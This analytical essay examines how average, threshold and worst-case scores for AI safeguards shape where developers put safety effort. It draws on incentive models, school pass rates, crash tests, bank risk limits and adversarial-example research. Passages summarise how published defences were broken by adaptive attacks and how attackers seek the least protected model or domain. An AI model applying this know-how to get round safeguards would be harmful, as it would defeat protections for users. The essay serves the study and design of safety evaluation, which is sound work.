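Switching to the weakest-domain score cuts the failure rate in the rare domain tenfold but raises the average failure rate fivefold. Both developers could publish a respectable figure. The one scored on its average would report that its safeguards held 99.9% of the time, and the one scored on its weakest domain would report 99.5% in that domain.

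A bigger budget doesn't remove the imbalance under the average score. With fewer than 4.6 units, the developer would spend nothing on the rare domain. Above that, it would split each extra unit equally between the two domains, but the rare domain would still fail 99 times as often as the common one. To get both failure rates down to 0.05%, the developer would need 10.6 units, about 77% more than it has.

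Whether the switch is worthwhile depends on how much harm each failure does. Suppose each domain's share of harmful requests is the same in real use as in the test, and a rare failure does *h* times as much harm as a common one. Total harm is then proportional to 0.99 times the common failure rate plus 0.01*h* times the rare one. To minimize it, the developer should give the common domain ln(99/*h*) more units than the rare domain. A weakest-domain score produces an equal split, which minimizes total harm only when *h* is 99.

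The next table compares the best split of effort with the split each score would produce. Harm is per 100,000 harmful requests, and one common failure counts as one unit of harm.

| Harm of a rare failure | Best effort, common and rare | Harm under average score | Harm under weakest-domain score | Harm under best split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.30 and 0.70 | 99 | 498 | 99 |
| 10 | 4.15 and 1.85 | 545 | 543 | 313 |
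| 99 | 3.00 and 3.00 | 4,954 | 986 | 986 |
| 1,000 | 1.84 and 4.16 | 49,587 | 5,472 | 3,133 |

If a failure in the rare domain does ten times as much harm as one in the common domain, the best split of effort leaves failure rates of about 0.16% in the common domain and 1.6% in the rare one. If it does 1,000 times as much harm, the best split leaves about 1.6% in the common domain and 0.16% in the rare one. Even a developer optimizing for the weakest-domain score would then put too little effort into the rare domain, because that score counts a 0.5% failure rate as equally bad in both.

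Even when it isn't ideal, the weakest-domain score leads to less harm than the average if a rare failure is more than about ten times as harmful as a common one (the exact threshold is the square root of 99). Most people would say that help with a biological weapon exceeds harassment by far more than that. They might well put the ratio between two kinds of fraud below the threshold, in which case the average would be the safer score to publish.

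These thresholds depend on how often harmful requests come from each domain. If one harmful request in 1,000 came from the rare domain, an equal split would be right at a ratio of 999. The thresholds also depend on the assumption that effort works equally well in both domains. If a unit of effort did half as much in the rare domain, a developer judged on its weakest domain would put four units there and two into the common domain, and both would fail 1.4% of the time. Scoring a developer on its weakest domain directs effort to problems that are harder to fix, whether or not that effort would prevent more harm elsewhere.

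### When an average does not cause neglect

The example assumes that work on one domain does nothing for the other. Many safety measures, such as a filter that is better at recognising disguised requests on any subject, probably help with both. Suppose half of every unit of effort carries over to the other domain. A developer judged on its average would then put all six units into the common domain, since some of the benefit reaches the rare one anyway. Without any direct effort, the rare domain would receive the equivalent of three units and fail 0.5% of the time, the same rate as under the weakest-domain score without carry-over.

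In Haupt and colleagues' notation, this is a large entry in *M* linking two items. The size of such entries for real safeguards has to be measured. The average and child-safety results moved in opposite directions between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, so progress on one doesn't always carry over to the other.

A developer may also care about harm for its own sake. If it shares society's aims completely, it needs no score to direct it, and the best bonus in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model is zero. Partial concern can be enough when a rare failure is extremely harmful, but may shift effort much less when the failure is only moderately severe. Suppose the developer in the example cares mainly about its average but also counts actual harm at a tenth of that weight. If a rare failure is 1,000 times as harmful as a common one, the developer splits its effort almost equally, with 3.04 units for the common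 domain and 2.96 for the rare one. If it is ten times as harmful, the same concern raises the rare domain's share only from 0.70 units to 1.0.

A developer will keep working on what the score doesn't measure only if it cares about outcomes. General willingness to work isn't enough, because a worker who is happy to do either task will switch to the measured one for even a small reward. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's remodelling example, any bonus for punctuality reduces effort on the unmeasured qualities to zero.

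Liability can have the same effect as concern. If a developer had to pay for all the harm its model caused, it would choose the best split of effort whatever score it published, provided that the damages mattered much more to it than the score. The closest case in Holmstrom and Milgrom is a worker who uses an asset, such as a machine or a brand, whose condition nobody can measure. An employee with a bonus for output may neglect the asset, but an independent contractor who owns it bears the loss from neglect, so the employer can safely offer a strong reward for output. They cite fast-food chains, where franchisees kept at least 90% of sales while managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentives.

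Owners can be too careful with an asset, and a strong reward for output counteracts that. A developer that feared lawsuits might refuse many harmless requests unless customers also rewarded it for being useful.

However, liability is weakest for the largest harms. A company can't pay more than it is worth, and victims may be unable to prove which model helped an attacker. If the developer expected to pay for all the harm from common failures but only a tenth of the harm from rare ones, it would treat a true ratio of 1,000 as a ratio of 100. It would then divide its effort about equally, although the best split would give the rare domain more than twice as much as the common one.

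Published scores are one of several influences on how a company divides its effort. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), which simulates how public benchmarks steer development, leaves out the safety frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have maintained since 2023 or 2024, but acknowledges that these also influence the direction of research. A framework that blocks a release until the model passes a dangerous-capability test could protect work on a rare domain that has almost no weight in the average.

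Dividing up the work can also help. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that an employer who can choose how to group tasks should put the easily measured ones in one job and the hard-to-measure ones in another, with strong incentives only in the first. A developer could apply this by giving a red team its own budget and never judging it on the headline figure. Managers would still set that budget, though, and might do so with the headline figure in mind.

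### When a worst-case score gives no incentive

Worst-case results are often pass or fail, depending on whether testers found a working attack. Suppose the developer with six units of effort passes only if its failure rate is below 0.1% in both domains. That would take at least 4.6 units per domain, or 9.2 in all, so the developer fails however it divides its six units. It gets the same public result whether it works hard on the rare domain or ignores it, so it gets no reward for improvements that are possible and valuable.

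A pass mark that is too easy has a similar problem. At 1%, the developer needs 2.3 units in each domain, and the score gives it no reason to use the remaining 1.4. A mark encourages much extra work only if it is slightly beyond the developer's current level and achievable with its resources. A single mark can't meet that condition for both a leading developer and one that is far behind.

When testing involves chance, the threshold for passing is less sharp, but early progress still earns little reward. Suppose testers make 1,000 independent attempts to break the model in the rare domain, and it passes only if none succeeds. At the 5% failure rate that results under an average score, the chance of passing is effectively zero. A tenfold improvement, to 0.5%, raises it to only 0.7%. A further tenfold improvement, to 0.05%, would raise it to 61%. Almost all the reward comes from the second improvement,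 although the first prevents ten times as many failures. A developer unsure of achieving the second might reasonably skip the first, while a graded measure such as cost to break could reward both.

The one-item formula leads to the same conclusion from the designer's side. If effort can't change the result, *x* is zero, and so is the best weight, xw/(x + rs), however important the failure is. Haupt and colleagues didn't collect evidence on tests that every AI model fails, so this is a prediction of their formal model. The prediction also stops applying once some AI models pass, as the two strongest did against FAR.AI's toolkit.

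A score for the weakest domain can stop rewarding improvement even without a pass mark. If nothing could bring the rare domain below 1%, the developer would gain nothing by pushing the common domain below 1%. It could stop work on the common domain after 4.6 units of effort, leaving it twenty times worse than under an average score.

### Several developers, one evaluation

The analysis so far considers a single developer, but published scores also rank developers against each other. In *Leaderboard Incentives*, Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026) model benchmarks as a game in which competing developers strategically allocate resources for post-training, the stage after pretraining. Haupt and colleagues extend their own model to two identical labs competing for a prize that goes to the lab with the higher score. In this model, a bigger prize increases both labs' effort on every activity by the same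 factor, so it doesn't change how they divide their effort.

Noise matters more in this contest than for a lab on its own. When luck has more influence on who wins, extra work raises a lab's chance of winning by less. Their equations imply that doubling the standard deviation of the noise would halve both labs' effort. A ranking based on one erratic red-teaming result could therefore motivate developers less than one based on a steadier measure of the same failures.

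Competition can also make developers resemble each other. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) models developers that each divide their investment among several capabilities. A developer's payoff is its average chance of beating each rival, with capabilities weighted the same way for every developer, minus the cost of its investment. Developers that are equally good at turning investment into each capability can settle on the same profile, because the shared evaluation gives them the same reasons to invest. Under some further conditions, developers with similar strengths end up with similar profiles.

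In the two-domain example, every developer judged on the same average might put 5.30 units of effort into the common domain and 0.70 into the rare one. All their models would fail about 5% of the time in the rare domain, so a malicious user refused by one model would have a fair chance with the next. A shared weakest-domain score would also lead developers to the same split, but their models would fail 0.5% of the time in each domain.

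Different strengths can lead developers to invest in different capabilities. In one of Raman and colleagues' examples, two developers compete on two capabilities, each is four times as productive as its rival in one of them, and each invests entirely in its own strength. This variety is useful to customers choosing a coding assistant, but in safety it also benefits attackers, who can look for the model whose developer neglected the domain they care about.

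Very sharp rankings can prevent developers from settling on a stable level of investment. Raman and colleagues give an example with two developers in which even a slight lead almost guarantees a win. If they are level, each gains by investing a little more. If one is ahead, the other gains by overtaking it.

The theory was compared with ratings from March 2024 to September 2026 on LM Arena, a public leaderboard where people vote between models' answers. Developers improved more in the categories where they had been further behind. For each extra 10 points a developer lagged in a category, its next leading model improved by 4.8 points more. Rating noise can produce some of this pattern, because the successor to a model with an unluckily low rating tends to appear improved. A separate check put that effect at about one point in ten. Developers still kept some of their own strengths, and the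 data showed no general convergence on one profile.

Raman and colleagues don't claim that the leaderboard caused the catching up. Their categories are also subjects such as coding and creative writing, and safety may differ because customers notice bad code sooner than a weak safeguard against a request they would never make. If developers also respond to gaps in safety, they can do so only when someone publishes results by category. In the two-domain example, a developer with a 5% failure rate in the rare domain would fail ten times as often there as a rival at 0.5%, but would still have the better average.

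## What happened when schools, carmakers and banks were judged by such measures?

The models in the previous section predict that people will move effort towards whatever raises their score and away from competing work. Schools, carmakers and banks have worked under comparable measures for long enough to show how far this happens. The evidence is best for schools, because economists could compare pupils taught before and after a reform. The evidence for carmakers consists of crash tests on a few car models, and the main results for banks are mathematical.

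### Pass rates in Chicago

The No Child Left Behind Act, which took effect in 2002, judged American schools largely by the share of pupils who reached a "proficient" score in reading and maths. Chicago had introduced a similar system in 1996. A school judged by its pass rate gets credit when a pupil moves from just below the mark to just above it, but not when a very weak pupil becomes a weak one or a good pupil becomes an excellent one.

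*Left Behind By Design* (Neal and Schanzenbach, 2007) used Chicago test scores to see which pupils benefited from the reforms. It compared fifth graders (aged ten or eleven) who sat the tests soon after each reform with earlier fifth graders who had similar scores in third grade. Pupils in the middle of the range did better in both subjects. The weakest pupils did not improve in either, and the evidence of gains among the strongest was mixed.

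An invented example shows why a pass mark would produce this pattern. Suppose the pass mark is 60 and a pupil's score varies randomly around an expected value, with a standard deviation of 10 points. Suppose also that a term of extra help raises any pupil's expected score by three points.

| Expected score before help | Chance of passing before | Chance of passing after | Gain, in percentage points |
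|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.2 |
| 40 | 2.3% | 4.5% | 2.2 |
| 50 | 15.9% | 24.2% | 8.3 |
| 60 | 50.0% | 61.8% | 11.8 |
| 70 | 84.1% | 90.3% | 6.2 |
| 80 | 97.7% | 98.9% | 1.2 |

Every pupil would learn the same amount from the help, so the school's average score would rise equally whichever of them got it. But helping the pupil at 60 would raise the pass rate more than 50 times as much as helping the pupil at 30.

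The weakness of comparing year groups is that other things may have changed in Chicago at the same time. But a general improvement in teaching would probably have raised the weakest pupils' scores too. Neal and Schanzenbach conclude that the choice of proficiency standard determines how much time teachers give to pupils of different abilities, and they cite related results for sixth graders after the 1996 reform. They infer how teachers divided their time from pupils' scores, because the data don't record teachers' hours. New lesson plans that happened to suit average pupils could have had a similar effect on scores.

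C-SAIL, an education research centre, recommends replacing the pass rate with an index that has as many performance categories as possible and gives pupils' growth more weight than their level. In the example, extra categories could mean that the school earned a point for each mark a pupil reached out of 30, 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80. The extra help would then earn an expected 0.30 points for the pupil at 60 and 0.23 for the pupil at 30. Helping the pupil near the old pass mark would earn the school about a third more, instead of more than fifty times as much.

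A developer with a pass mark for each category of harmful request would be tempted, as Chicago's schools were, to concentrate on the categories closest to passing. Because AI developers write many of their own tests, it could also move the pass mark, which the schools could not do.

### The untested side of the car

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American nonprofit, crashes new cars and publishes ratings from good to poor. For years its main frontal test crashed 40% of the car's width into a barrier, and by 2012 nearly every model did well on it. That year IIHS added a harsher test, in which only the outer 25% of the car's front hits a barrier at 40 miles per hour. Such a crash, for example into a tree or pole, bypasses most of the structure that normally absorbs the impact. IIHS ran this "small overlap" test on the driver's side only, because many cars on the road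 carry no passenger.

Carmakers responded quickly. According to IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016), 13 manufacturers had made structural changes to 97 vehicles by then, and nearly three-quarters of these earned a good rating afterwards. IIHS then crash-tested the passenger side of seven small SUVs that had good driver-side ratings. Only one would have earned a good rating on the passenger side. Three would have been rated acceptable, two marginal and one, the Toyota RAV4, poor.

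In the RAV4, the barrier pushed the structure up to 13 inches further into the cabin on the passenger's side than on the driver's side, and the door opened. The Nissan Rogue had 10 inches more intrusion on the passenger's side, and the pillar that holds its door hinges tore off. Of the seven cars, only these two looked different on the two sides once engineers removed the bumper covers. The Subaru Forester and Mazda CX-5 also did substantially worse on the passenger's side, probably because their makers had used stronger or thicker material on the driver's side, which a visual inspection would not have shown.

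Toyota said it had improved the driver's side immediately instead of waiting to re-engineer both sides. IIHS had encouraged this so that more vehicles would get some improvement sooner. The approach was reasonable as a temporary measure, but it left out front-seat passengers, and more than 1,600 people in the right front seat died in frontal crashes in 2014.

Seven vehicles is a small sample, and some of the differences had other causes. The supports for the steering wheel and pedals strengthen the driver's side of any car, and the gaps for two models were small enough to be normal variation between tests. The best evidence that the test mattered comes from the older 40% test. When IIHS ran it on the passenger's side of the RAV4 and the Honda CR-V, both performed well enough for a good rating. Many of these models are also sold in countries that drive on the left, where other organisations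 run the 40% test on the American passenger's side. Only IIHS ran the small overlap test, so nobody was testing the passenger's side that way. Evidence from two cars is only suggestive, and an impact across 40% of the front may be easier to withstand on both sides.

IIHS began to rate the passenger's side in 2017. The Truth About Cars' *IIHS Throws Another Hurdle at Automakers* (2017) reported that none of the midsize cars in the first round had a marginal or poor structure. The most urgent remaining problem was that airbags and seat belts did not protect passengers' heads well enough. The following April, five of seven small SUVs earned good ratings, according to the trade magazine FenderBender (2018). By then IIHS required a good or acceptable passenger-side rating for its highest award, Top Safety Pick+.

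Going from one good result in seven to five in seven is a large change, although chance alone would produce an improvement at least that big about one time in 20. The vehicles in the two groups may also have been different models. The ratings can't explain all of the improvement either. The Hyundai Tucson, the SUV that did well in 2016, was a recent redesign released before anyone rated the passenger's side. Other makers may have planned to fix both sides at their next redesign anyway. IIHS had announced in June 2016 that it might introduce the rating, so makers had more than a year to prepare.

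The small overlap test is close to worst-case reporting because IIHS added a severe test once nearly every model did well on the easier one, and published the results. The new test got makers to solve a hard engineering problem within a few years, but several of them solved it only on the driver's side, which was the side IIHS tested. For AI safeguards, the equivalent of the passenger's side might be an untested language or a subject that no red team covers. This kind of neglect is more dangerous in AI for two reasons. A car has only two front corners, so IIHS could test both, whereas nobody can list all the ways to attack a model. Attackers also look for a model's weak points, whereas the side of a car that hits a tree is a matter of chance.

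### A loss limit that ignores the size of the loss

Value at risk, or VaR, is a loss that a bank is expected to exceed only with a small stated probability over a stated period. If a bank's one-day VaR at 1% is $10 million, it is expected to lose more than that on about one day in 100. The figure is the same whether the bank would lose $11 million or $11 billion on such a day. From 1998, international rules let large banks use VaR to calculate how much capital they needed against market losses.

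*Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management* (Basak and Shapiro, 2001) examines how a firm behaves when it must keep its value at risk (VaR) below a limit. The firm dislikes losses and would limit its risk somewhat even without the rule. It chooses how much wealth to buy, at market prices, for each possible future state of the market. A dollar that arrives during a crash costs more, relative to its probability, than one that arrives in good times.

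A simplified version with three states shows the result. The firm has $100 to invest, interest is zero, and its utility is the logarithm of its final wealth. The relative price in the table is the price of a dollar in a state divided by the probability of that state. The bad state has a probability of 0.15 and a relative price of 1.6, so a dollar in that state costs 0.15 × 1.6, or 24 cents.

| | Good state | Bad state | Worst state |
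|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| Relative price of a dollar | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Final wealth with no limit | $125.0 | $62.5 | $41.7 |
| Final wealth under a VaR limit | $118.8 | $80.0 | $39.6 |
| Final wealth under a limit on expected losses | $115.0 | $80.0 | $60.0 |

Without a regulatory limit, a firm with logarithmic utility divides its budget among the possible states in proportion to their probabilities: $80 on the good state, $15 on the bad one and $5 on the worst. Suppose a regulator then requires the firm to have at most a 5% chance of ending with less than $80. The firm has to raise its wealth in the bad state to $80, which costs $19.20 instead of $15. It takes the extra $4.20 from its spending on the other two states. Its VaR at 5% falls from $37.50 to $20, but its loss in the worst state rises from $58.30 to $60.40.

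When there are many possible states, the firm can choose which ones to leave unprotected. Basak and Shapiro prove that it will choose the worst ones, because they are the most expensive to insure against, and that their total probability will be exactly what the limit allows. The firm fully insures against moderate losses and lets severe ones grow. The proof does not assume that the firm is reckless or acting in bad faith.

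The last row of the table shows their proposed alternative, which limits expected losses instead of the probability of a loss. Each shortfall below $80 counts in proportion to its size and to the price of a dollar in that state. The limit here allows shortfalls worth $2.40 at today's prices, and the firm keeps $60 in the worst state, much more than it would with no limit.

In Basak and Shapiro's calculations, a firm under a VaR limit lost only 1% to 10% more in the worst states than a firm with no limit, and it was much safer against moderate losses. The gap was often far bigger when they compared a VaR limit with a limit on expected losses. A firm with logarithmic utility and a three-month horizon lost nearly twice as much in the worst states under the VaR limit, and in the most extreme case the loss was 16 times as large. But the highest ratios compare a loose VaR limit with a tight limit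 on expected losses, so they partly reflect a difference in strictness.

The limit can also encourage gambling. If the firm is in danger of finishing below the floor as the deadline approaches, it may hold more stocks than a firm with no limit would, hoping that a rise in the market will bring it back above.

These results assume that the limit applies only to final wealth. Armstrong, Brigo and Tse (2020), in *The importance of dynamic risk constraints for limited liability operators*, cite later work by Cuoco and colleagues (2008), who found that a VaR limit can reduce risk-taking across the board if the firm has to meet it continuously. *Value-at-risk-based risk management in a jump-diffusion model*, also later, allows for sudden jumps in prices and finds that they make the problem milder, because the firm moves closer to insuring against every loss. How much the flaw in VaR matters therefore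 depends on how often somebody checks the limit and on how markets behave.

### Expected shortfall and the trader who can walk away

In May 2012, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank regulation, proposed replacing VaR with expected shortfall, according to Central Banking's *Basel Committee proposes scrapping VAR*. Expected shortfall is the average result in the worst x% of cases. The committee said it wanted to capture "tail risk" better, and the final standard gives the same reason, as quoted in FindKnowDo's *Basel Committee Tightens Capital Requirements for Market Risk*. According to the commentary *Basel Committee's fundamental review of the trading book*, the committee concluded that weaknesses in the VaR rules had left banks with far too little capital against their trading positions before the 2008 financial crisis.

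The mathematician Paul Embrechts criticized the change in *Mooted VAR substitute cannot be back-tested, says top quant*, arguing that supervisors could not properly check expected shortfall against later losses. Checking VaR is fairly simple because a supervisor can count the days when a bank's losses exceed it. For a 1% VaR, there should be two or three such days in 250 trading days. To check expected shortfall at 1%, the supervisor would have to judge the average size of those two or three losses, and one unusual day could dominate that average. Armstrong and Brigo (2017), in *Optimizing S-shaped utility and implications for risk management*, cite later work arguing that expected shortfall can be back-tested, but they object that it can fail to restrain the people who most need restraint.

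A trader with limited liability gets a bonus if her bets succeed. If they fail badly, she loses her job and perhaps her reputation, but the bank bears the rest of the loss. Beyond a certain point, a larger loss does her little or no further harm.

Suppose there is a 0.1% chance of a market disaster, and investors will pay 2.5 cents for each dollar of insurance against it. That is 25 times the expected payout, but frightened investors might accept the price. A trader who sells $1,000 of this insurance and keeps the $25 in cash has a 99.9% chance of making $25 and a 0.1% chance of losing $975.

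A regulator limits her expected shortfall over the worst 5% of cases. These consist of the disaster, with a probability of 0.1%, and another 4.9% in which she makes $25. The average over the worst 5% is therefore:

(0.1 × −975 + 4.9 × 25) / 5 = 5

By this measure she gains $5 even in her worst cases, so the limit doesn't restrict her. If she sells $1 billion of insurance, the measure shows a gain of $5 million, although the bank now has a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $975 million. The worst 5% of cases include enough small gains to outweigh that loss.

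This works whenever insurance costs at least 1/*p* times its expected payout, where *p* is the share of cases that the limit covers. For a limit on the worst 5%, that is 20 times. Armstrong and Brigo's theorem covers markets in which traders can buy or sell any payoff and the ratio of price to expected payout has no upper bound as the states get worse. There, an expected-shortfall limit doesn't stop the trader from getting as close as she likes to the best outcome that her preferences allow. A VaR limit is weaker, so it doesn't stop her either.

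Real markets may not meet these conditions. Armstrong and Brigo (2019), in *The ineffectiveness of coherent risk measures*, found that if traders can hold only assets with normally distributed returns, beating a 1% limit would require unrealistically high returns for the risk. With options on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, whether traders could beat the limit depended heavily on which probability model the risk manager chose. Under some plausible models that allowed for extreme price movements, the limit failed even when it covered only a very small share of cases. The analysis also assumes that a trader can sell unlimited amounts without moving the price, which nobody can do.

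Armstrong and Brigo suggest a limit based on the risk manager's own utility, in which large losses count more than proportionately. If the limit applied to the expected square of the loss, for example, doubling the insurance sold would quadruple the measured risk, and small gains elsewhere would not offset it. Armstrong and colleagues show that a strict enough limit on VaR or expected shortfall also restrains such a trader if it applies at every moment and she can trade only the underlying assets. They argue that an expected-shortfall limit may fail again if she can also trade derivatives such as options, because she can then keep renewing small bets that a disaster won't happen.

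### Averages, thresholds and tail measures

The Chicago results and Basak and Shapiro's theorem both support the conclusion that thresholds encourage neglect of the worst cases. The school has little reason to help its weakest pupils because they are the hardest to bring up to the passing mark, and the firm leaves its worst states uninsured because they are the most expensive to insure up to the threshold. A safety score that counts only whether each category passes would probably lead a developer to neglect the categories with the worst failures, even if the developer had introduced the score to draw attention to them.

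The evidence about averages is much less direct, because none of these cases compares an average with a worst-case measure. Judging Chicago's schools by their average test score would at least have given them some reason to help their weakest pupils. But it could also have led them to focus on the pupils whose scores were easiest to raise, and the Chicago study can't show how strong that effect would have been.

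The lesson for tail measures depends on what they record. Armstrong and Brigo's trader succeeds because her loss can grow without limit while the gains around it hide it. An attack success rate can't exceed 100%, so her strategy wouldn't work on an expected shortfall calculated from success rates. But a success rate has this ceiling only because it ignores severity, much as VaR ignores the size of any loss beyond its threshold. Weighting failures by severity would fix that but remove the ceiling, and a developer that could never pay for the worst harms would then partly resemble the trader.

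The crash tests suggest that a demanding public test can change products within a few years, but also that a developer could score very well on such a test while leaving a similar weakness that it narrowly misses. IIHS found the weakness in the SUVs because it later ran a test that their makers had no reason to prepare for.

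## What did research on adversarial examples learn from worst-case scores?

Researchers who study adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model go wrong, have judged their own work by a worst-case score for about a decade. The best-known examples are photographs. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues found that a change too small for a person to notice could make an image classifier misidentify what a picture shows.

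### Accuracy under attack

Ordinary accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it labels correctly under every permitted change to the image:

robust accuracy = (1/*N*) Σᵢ min over δ in Δ of 1[*f*(*xᵢ* + δ) = *yᵢ*]

*N* is the number of test images, *f* gives the classifier's label for an image, *yᵢ* is the correct label of image *xᵢ*, and δ is a change from the permitted set Δ. The bracket is 1 if the label is right and 0 if it is wrong. Because the formula takes the minimum, an image scores 0 if any permitted change makes the classifier label it wrongly. The most studied version uses CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks. Each colour value in a photograph runs from 0 to 255, and the attacker may change it by up to 8.

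Random changes within that limit reduce a classifier's accuracy only slightly. In *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022), an ordinary classifier labelled 94.4% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and 91.3% after random changes. When an attacker searched for harmful changes of the same size, the classifier's accuracy fell to 1.25%.

Robust accuracy is still partly an average, as Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) point out in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. It takes the worst change to each image and then averages over the images, like the "strongest attack per prompt" figure for the invented developer. It also can't be calculated exactly for a large model, because the number of permitted versions of one small photograph has thousands of digits. Researchers instead run an attack and report the share of images the model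 still classifies correctly, so a weak attack makes the score too high.

### Nine defences, tested again

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) showed in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that the scores could make a defence look stronger than it was. They examined nine defences from papers accepted that year at a leading machine-learning conference, all said to withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the model. The usual attacks follow the gradient, a calculation of how the model's error changes as each pixel changes. Seven of the defences relied on making that calculation useless, sometimes by accident, so the standard attacks could no longer find the harmful changes even though they still existed.

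Athalye and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence while keeping to the limits its own designers had set. They defeated six of the seven completely and one partly. Accuracy under attack was 0% for four of the defences and 5%, 9% and 55% for the other three. (Some of the papers combined their defence with a second technique, and these figures leave that out.)

The 55% came from a test on handwritten digits, a much easier task than CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, the best defence had a robust accuracy of 47%. It used adversarial training, which searches for the worst permitted change to each image and trains the model to label the changed image correctly. This is almost exactly what robust accuracy measures.

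The pattern continued after 2018. University of Pennsylvania lecture notes on robust learning list 13 more published defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke in 2020. Several of the papers proposing those defences had included their own adaptive attacks. This isn't very surprising, since researchers testing their own defence have little reason to keep attacking it until it breaks.

Some evaluations also went back to using averages. In *A critique of the DeepSec Platform*, Carlini (2019) objected that a new testing platform scored each defence by its mean result over many attacks. A defence that always stopped nine attacks and never stopped the tenth would score 90%, even though an attacker could succeed every time by using the tenth.

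### A public ranking

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) created *RobustBench*, a public ranking that tried to stop researchers from choosing the attacks used to score their own models. It tests every model with the same four attacks, running each one only on the images where the earlier attacks failed. If anyone finds a stronger attack on a listed model, the ranking shows the lower score. Earlier tests of more than 50 published defences with these four attacks had found that robustness was overstated, often by more than ten percentage points according to *Auto-ART* (2026).

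To keep its evaluation standardised, RobustBench excludes models that behave randomly, and some other designs, because they often disable the standard attacks without making the model much more robust. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that this could bias the ranking, but they preferred reliable scores for some kinds of defence to unreliable scores for all.

Scores under these stricter conditions have risen a good deal. The best CIFAR-10 defence in the 2018 re-evaluation scored 47%, under nearly the same limit on changes. The leading entry from March 2021 scored 66.56%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 adversarially trained models in the ranking in July 2026, and the top score was 75.28%. None of those models dates from after 2024, so the gain since March 2021 took about three years. It was roughly half as large as the gain between 2018 and 2021.

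The worst-case score probably can't reach 100%. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) estimates that people label only about 90% of the attacked images correctly, because the attack changes roughly a tenth of them so much that the original label no longer fits. It predicts that models will also level off near 90%. Even with unlimited training images, reaching that level with current methods would take an estimated 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end chips.

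### The price in ordinary accuracy

Robust models make more mistakes on unaltered images. In Robey and colleagues' experiments, standard adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from 1.25% to 47.07% and lowered ordinary accuracy from 94.38% to 84.38%.

Bunzel measured this loss of ordinary accuracy across the whole ranking, because most papers on robust models don't report what the same model would have scored without the defence. Where ordinary accuracy was available for an undefended model with exactly the same architecture, the robust models scored lower by an average of 7.9 points on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet (a much larger collection of photographs) and 14.0 on CIFAR-100 (which has 100 classes). The most robust CIFAR-10 model has an ordinary accuracy of 93.6%, against 99.5% for the best ordinary model. It makes about 13 times as many mistakes when nobody is attacking, although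 part of that gap comes from differences in architecture.

But the trade-off between robustness and accuracy on ordinary images has become less severe. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models average 93.65% on ordinary images, compared with 87.49% for all 98 models in that track. The leading model is also more accurate on ordinary images than the 2021 leader (92.23%). Adversarial training lowers ordinary accuracy at any given time, but researchers trying to raise robust accuracy have found ways to improve both.

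### A threat that few attackers use

Gilmer and colleagues thought that much of this work addressed the wrong problem. They found well over fifty papers in which the attacker is given a random image and may change it only slightly. Most of these papers cited security as their motivation, but Gilmer and colleagues could not find a compelling real case in which an attacker would need the change to be undetectable.

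The favourite example in this research was a stop sign subtly altered so that a self-driving car misreads it. An attacker could instead knock the sign over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works from every angle. The car has to handle missing signs anyway. Someone who pirates a televised boxing match does need to fool an automated copyright filter, but the changes don't have to be subtle, because viewers won't mind if the picture is obviously cropped.

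They also showed that a defence could score well under the official rules and still fail against similar threats. One defence for images of handwritten digits had survived every attack within the rules. Its accuracy fell to 0% when they allowed larger changes that left the digit easy to read. A cruder kind of change, which needed no access to the model's workings, typically fooled it within six tries. Many defences also raise the error rate on unaltered images, which helps an attacker who submits ordinary pictures until the model misclassifies one.

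Later work on deployed systems contains similar criticisms. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed published "real-world" attacks and found that academics had carried out some of them without malice, and that these had no obvious criminal equivalent. For systems that detect network intrusions, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites a finding that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker ever using gradients.

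One reasonable reply is that attackers who never calculate a gradient may find the same weaknesses by trial and error, as *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) observes. Another comes from Croce and colleagues, who concede that resistance to small changes isn't enough for security but hold that it is necessary, and that research on it has helped with other problems, such as interpreting what a model has learned.

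Ian Goodfellow, one of Gilmer's co-authors, dissented in their paper, arguing that the number of errors matters less for security than whether attackers can easily find them and repeat them. He proposed choosing between models by estimating how often an attacker will be present. In Robey and colleagues' figures, adversarial training lowers accuracy by 10.0 points on ordinary images and raises it by 45.8 points on attacked ones. If all mistakes are equally harmful, adversarial training is worth using when attacks make up more than 10.0/(10.0 + 45.8), or 18%, of the inputs. The threshold is about 7% for the current leader, compared with a model that is 99.5% accurate on ordinary images but always fails under attack. Few image classifiers face attacks that often, though a mistake that an attacker chose may do far more harm than an accidental one.

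### Measures between the average and the worst case

Some researchers looked for a score that would be stricter than an average without being governed by the single worst change. Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, start from the loss ℓ, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. For each image they draw changes δ at random and calculate:

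(E[ℓ(*f*(*x* + δ), *y*)^*q*])^(1/*q*)

E is the average over the random changes. With *q* = 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As *q* grows, large losses count for more, and in the limit only the largest counts. Suppose one change in 100 produces a loss of 10 and the rest produce 0.1. The score is 0.2 at *q* = 1, 6.3 at *q* = 10 and 9.5 at *q* = 100, close to the worst case of 10.

The choice of *q* can decide which model scores better. On CIFAR-10, Rice and colleagues compared a classifier trained on randomly changed images with an adversarially trained one. The first had the lower loss at *q* = 1 (0.41 against 0.73) and at *q* = 10 (0.55 against 0.73), but the adversarially trained classifier had the lower loss at *q* = 100 (0.74 against 1.49). Robey and colleagues object that *q* has no clear practical meaning, so a developer would struggle to justify a value such as 10.

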